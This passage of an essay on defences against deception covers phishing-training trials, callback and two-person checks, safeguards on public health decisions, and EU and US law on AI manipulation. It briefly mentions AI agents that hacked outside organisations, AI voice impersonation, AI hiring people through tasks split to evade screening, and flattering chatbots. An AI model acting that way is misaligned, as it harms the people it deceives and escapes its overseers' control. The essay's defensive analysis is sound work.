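Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. They randomly assigned people to receive one of four kinds of lesson or just an error page.

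The lessons reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The content of the email mattered far more. Some emails fooled 1–2% of recipients, while others fooled about 30%. Staff who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

More than half of the visits to the lessons ended within ten seconds, and people completed fewer than a quarter of the lessons. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

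Training people to spot phishing can backfire. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of 14,000 employees, those who received lessons did worse than those who received none. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, found that training had a small benefit, but an email warning of consequences for future failures worked just as well. The team also found that training could make staff overconfident.

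Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 fake phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. They estimate that clicking on one email and seeing the lesson that followed made someone 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. This may be because people learned that clicking had no bad consequences. Lessons that urged people to report suspicious emails largely avoided this effect.

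Reporting may be the best thing to train, because one report can protect everyone else, much as a bystander's warning helped the software maintainer. The university's staff reported 5.6% of the fake emails and gave away a password in 3.0% of the tests that measured this. Suppose that people deal with a real attack one at a time and that the first report stops it. The chance that someone gives away a password before anyone reports is then about

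3.0 / (3.0 + 5.6) ≈ 35%.

Doubling the reporting rate would lower this to 21%. Halving the number of people who give away a password would have the same effect, but the training trials suggest this is hard.

### Checks on the act itself

An organisation can assume that somebody will eventually believe a false message, and make sure one deceived person is not enough to cause harm. For a payment, this usually means confirming the request through a separate channel, such as by calling a phone number already on file.

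In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and wanted help with a secret deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. A question like this can expose an impostor whose voice doesn't sound robotic, but an AI that has read the company's emails might be able to answer it, so calling Vigna back would have been safer.

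The evidence for callbacks comes mostly from individual cases like this one, but there is better evidence for separate checks on logins. Google reported in 2019 that asking people to confirm a login on their phone stopped 99% of mass phishing attacks and 90% of targeted ones. Codes sent by text message stopped 96% of mass attacks and 76% of targeted ones, probably because a fraudster can talk someone into reading out a code. Physical security keys stopped all attacks of both kinds. A key checks the website's address itself, so it still works when its owner believes the fraudster.

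Requiring **a second person** to approve an action helps if that person is willing to refuse. In another version of Milgram's experiment, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, and only 4 of the 40 real volunteers then went to 450 volts. But routine double checks can become a formality. In 2020 Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research on nurses double-checking medicines and found too little evidence to show that it prevents errors. One likely reason is that the second nurse often hears the first nurse's answer before checking, so a second person approving a payment should contact the supplier directly rather than rely on a colleague's account.

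Delaying a payment takes away the urgency that fraudsters depend on. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. Once the money has been sent, speed matters. In 2023 the FBI tried to freeze $758 million in about 3,000 cases and froze 71% of it. It tried only in cases it thought it could still act on, so most victims are unlikely to do as well.

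Sometimes a delay is dangerous, for example when a hospital urgently needs oxygen. An emergency procedure could bring in another manager immediately, so the payment goes through faster but still gets checked.

None of this works if a senior person can cancel the checks. The hospital in Hofling's study banned orders by telephone, but nearly all the nurses were ready to follow one anyway. Software that blocks a payment until both approvals are given, whoever is asking, is safer. Managers also have to follow the procedure themselves, because if the real chief executive often asks staff to skip it, a fake one who does the same will sound normal.

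### Checks on public decisions

A health ministry can't verify a medical study by phoning its author, so it needs other checks, most of which would delay its response in an emergency.

| Safeguard | What it could catch | Cost in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Access to raw data | Invented or misreported results | Days or weeks for an audit |
| Independent replication | Fraud or error by one team | Often months |
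| Separate sources of advice | A mistake by one adviser or AI | Little, if the advisers are ready beforehand |
| Verified public comments | False or stolen names | A few days, and some people may be afraid to comment |
| Published reasons | Reliance on a weak study | Some of officials' time |
| Monitoring for harm | Side effects that trials missed | Little delay, but some people suffer harm first |
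| An expiry date | Orders that outlast their evidence | A useful order may lapse |

The flu drug Tamiflu shows why access to data matters. Governments stockpiled it without seeing the full reports of many of its trials, and Britain had spent £424 million on its stockpile by 2014. That year, independent researchers who had campaigned for years to get the reports concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. They found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital, though other researchers have taken a more favourable view.

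It is harder to insist on replication in an emergency. On 16 June 2020 the RECOVERY trial announced that dexamethasone, a steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. Britain approved its use the same day. Researchers published the combined results of seven trials on 2 September, so waiting for them would have delayed approval by 78 days.

A reasonable compromise would let doctors use a treatment after one good trial whose data the regulator has examined, but require replication before the government makes the treatment compulsory. Patients could then get a useful treatment quickly, while a fraudster who wanted it made compulsory would have to fake or corrupt a second trial.

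Separate advisers help only if they don't all use the same dataset or AI. If they do, an error in that source could mislead all of them. A ministry could ask one group to work with a different model, or without AI, and to argue against the proposed order. When the ministry publishes its reasons, it should also state which AI tools the analysts used and which choices the tools suggested. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment mostly left this information out.

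Officials could check public comments for false names by emailing a random sample of the people named on them, and look more closely if anyone denies writing the comment. If 10% of the names are false, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. Not everyone will reply, so in practice the sample should be larger.

Monitoring works much better if an order starts with a small group. The harmful tablet in the earlier example gave one person in a thousand a heart attack. The ministry could first give it to 100,000 people over 60, chosen at random, and ask another 100,000 to wait. If 500 people in each group would have had heart attacks anyway, there would be about 600 among those taking the tablet. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so officials could stop after about 100 extra heart attacks instead of 10,000. If the tablet did work, though, the people who waited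 would miss its benefits.

Finally, an order should be easy to reverse. Officials often find it embarrassing to withdraw a policy, but an order with a 90-day limit ends unless somebody makes a fresh case for it. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a weaker version of this limit. Parliament voted on the Act every six months, and most of its temporary powers were due to expire after two years.

### What the law requires

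The EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a guide from the Danish regulator Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, states that the ban applies only if a system uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, gets people to do something they would not otherwise have done, and causes significant harm.

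The second condition may be difficult to prove, because a regulator investigating one person's losses has no control group.

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are AI (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Companies must also label deepfakes. AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to what they generate (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for missing marks at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For banned practices, it is €35 million or 7%.

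Enforcement of the EU's AI rules has only just begun. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when it gained its new powers in August (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Danish regulator finished its first inspections for banned AI practices in September, including some in telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Euronews describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test of the rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), but that investigation concerns AI agents that hacked outside organisations, not manipulation.

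American states have passed narrower laws. Since 2019, California has banned the use of bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote. Another Californian law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and lets people who are harmed sue. New York requires operators of AI companions to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects people's voices from unauthorised copying.

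A federal agency used an older rule to impose the best-known American penalty for AI impersonation. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million for faking the caller's number. The phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025.

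Phone companies are easier to find than anonymous callers, so requiring the companies to check their customers may work better than threatening the callers. The same reasoning applies to sites where AI agents hire people. The EU's Digital Services Act and America's INFORM Consumers Act both require online marketplaces to verify certain sellers. But on a hiring site the worker is the seller, so under a rule copied from these laws, the site would check the worker and leave the client anonymous. A useful rule would require the site to identify whoever is paying and to review all of a client's tasks together, since screening each listing separately would miss a plan carefully split across several of them.

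### The price of suspicion

All these defences could make people too suspicious. Someone who distrusts every message may ignore a real fraud alert from their bank or good advice from a doctor. Guo and colleagues point out that people already doubt true news more than they believe false news.

The recent trials are somewhat reassuring. In Guo's experiment, the briefings did not reduce people's belief in true claims. Orchinik and Rand's warning lowered general trust in AI by less than one point out of 100, a drop that could be due to chance. But they did not test whether the warning also makes people harder to persuade of something true and useful, such as the evidence against a conspiracy theory.

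Disclosure may also hurt honest organisations more than dishonest ones. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the AI's instructions thought worse of the campaign behind it and wanted stronger penalties. A health service that said its chatbot was trying to persuade people to get vaccinated might lose some of its influence, while a fraudster would avoid that loss by hiding its chatbot's purpose.

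Checking a few kinds of risky requests takes much less time than being suspicious of every message. If a company's 10,000 employees each receive 100 emails a day and spend an extra five seconds being suspicious of each one, the company loses about 1,400 hours of work every day. If 50 of those emails ask to change a supplier's bank details, and confirming each change by phone takes five minutes, the calls take about four hours in total. Staff can then read the rest of their email normally. A family can similarly agree to hang up and call back whenever a relative asks for money.

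Checks by a bank or a colleague don't help when there is no single dangerous act. For example, a person may gradually stop asking friends for advice because a flattering chatbot is always available, and there is never a moment when a bank or a colleague could step in. Warnings may still help, but they would have to work for months, and the trials tested them only in a single conversation.
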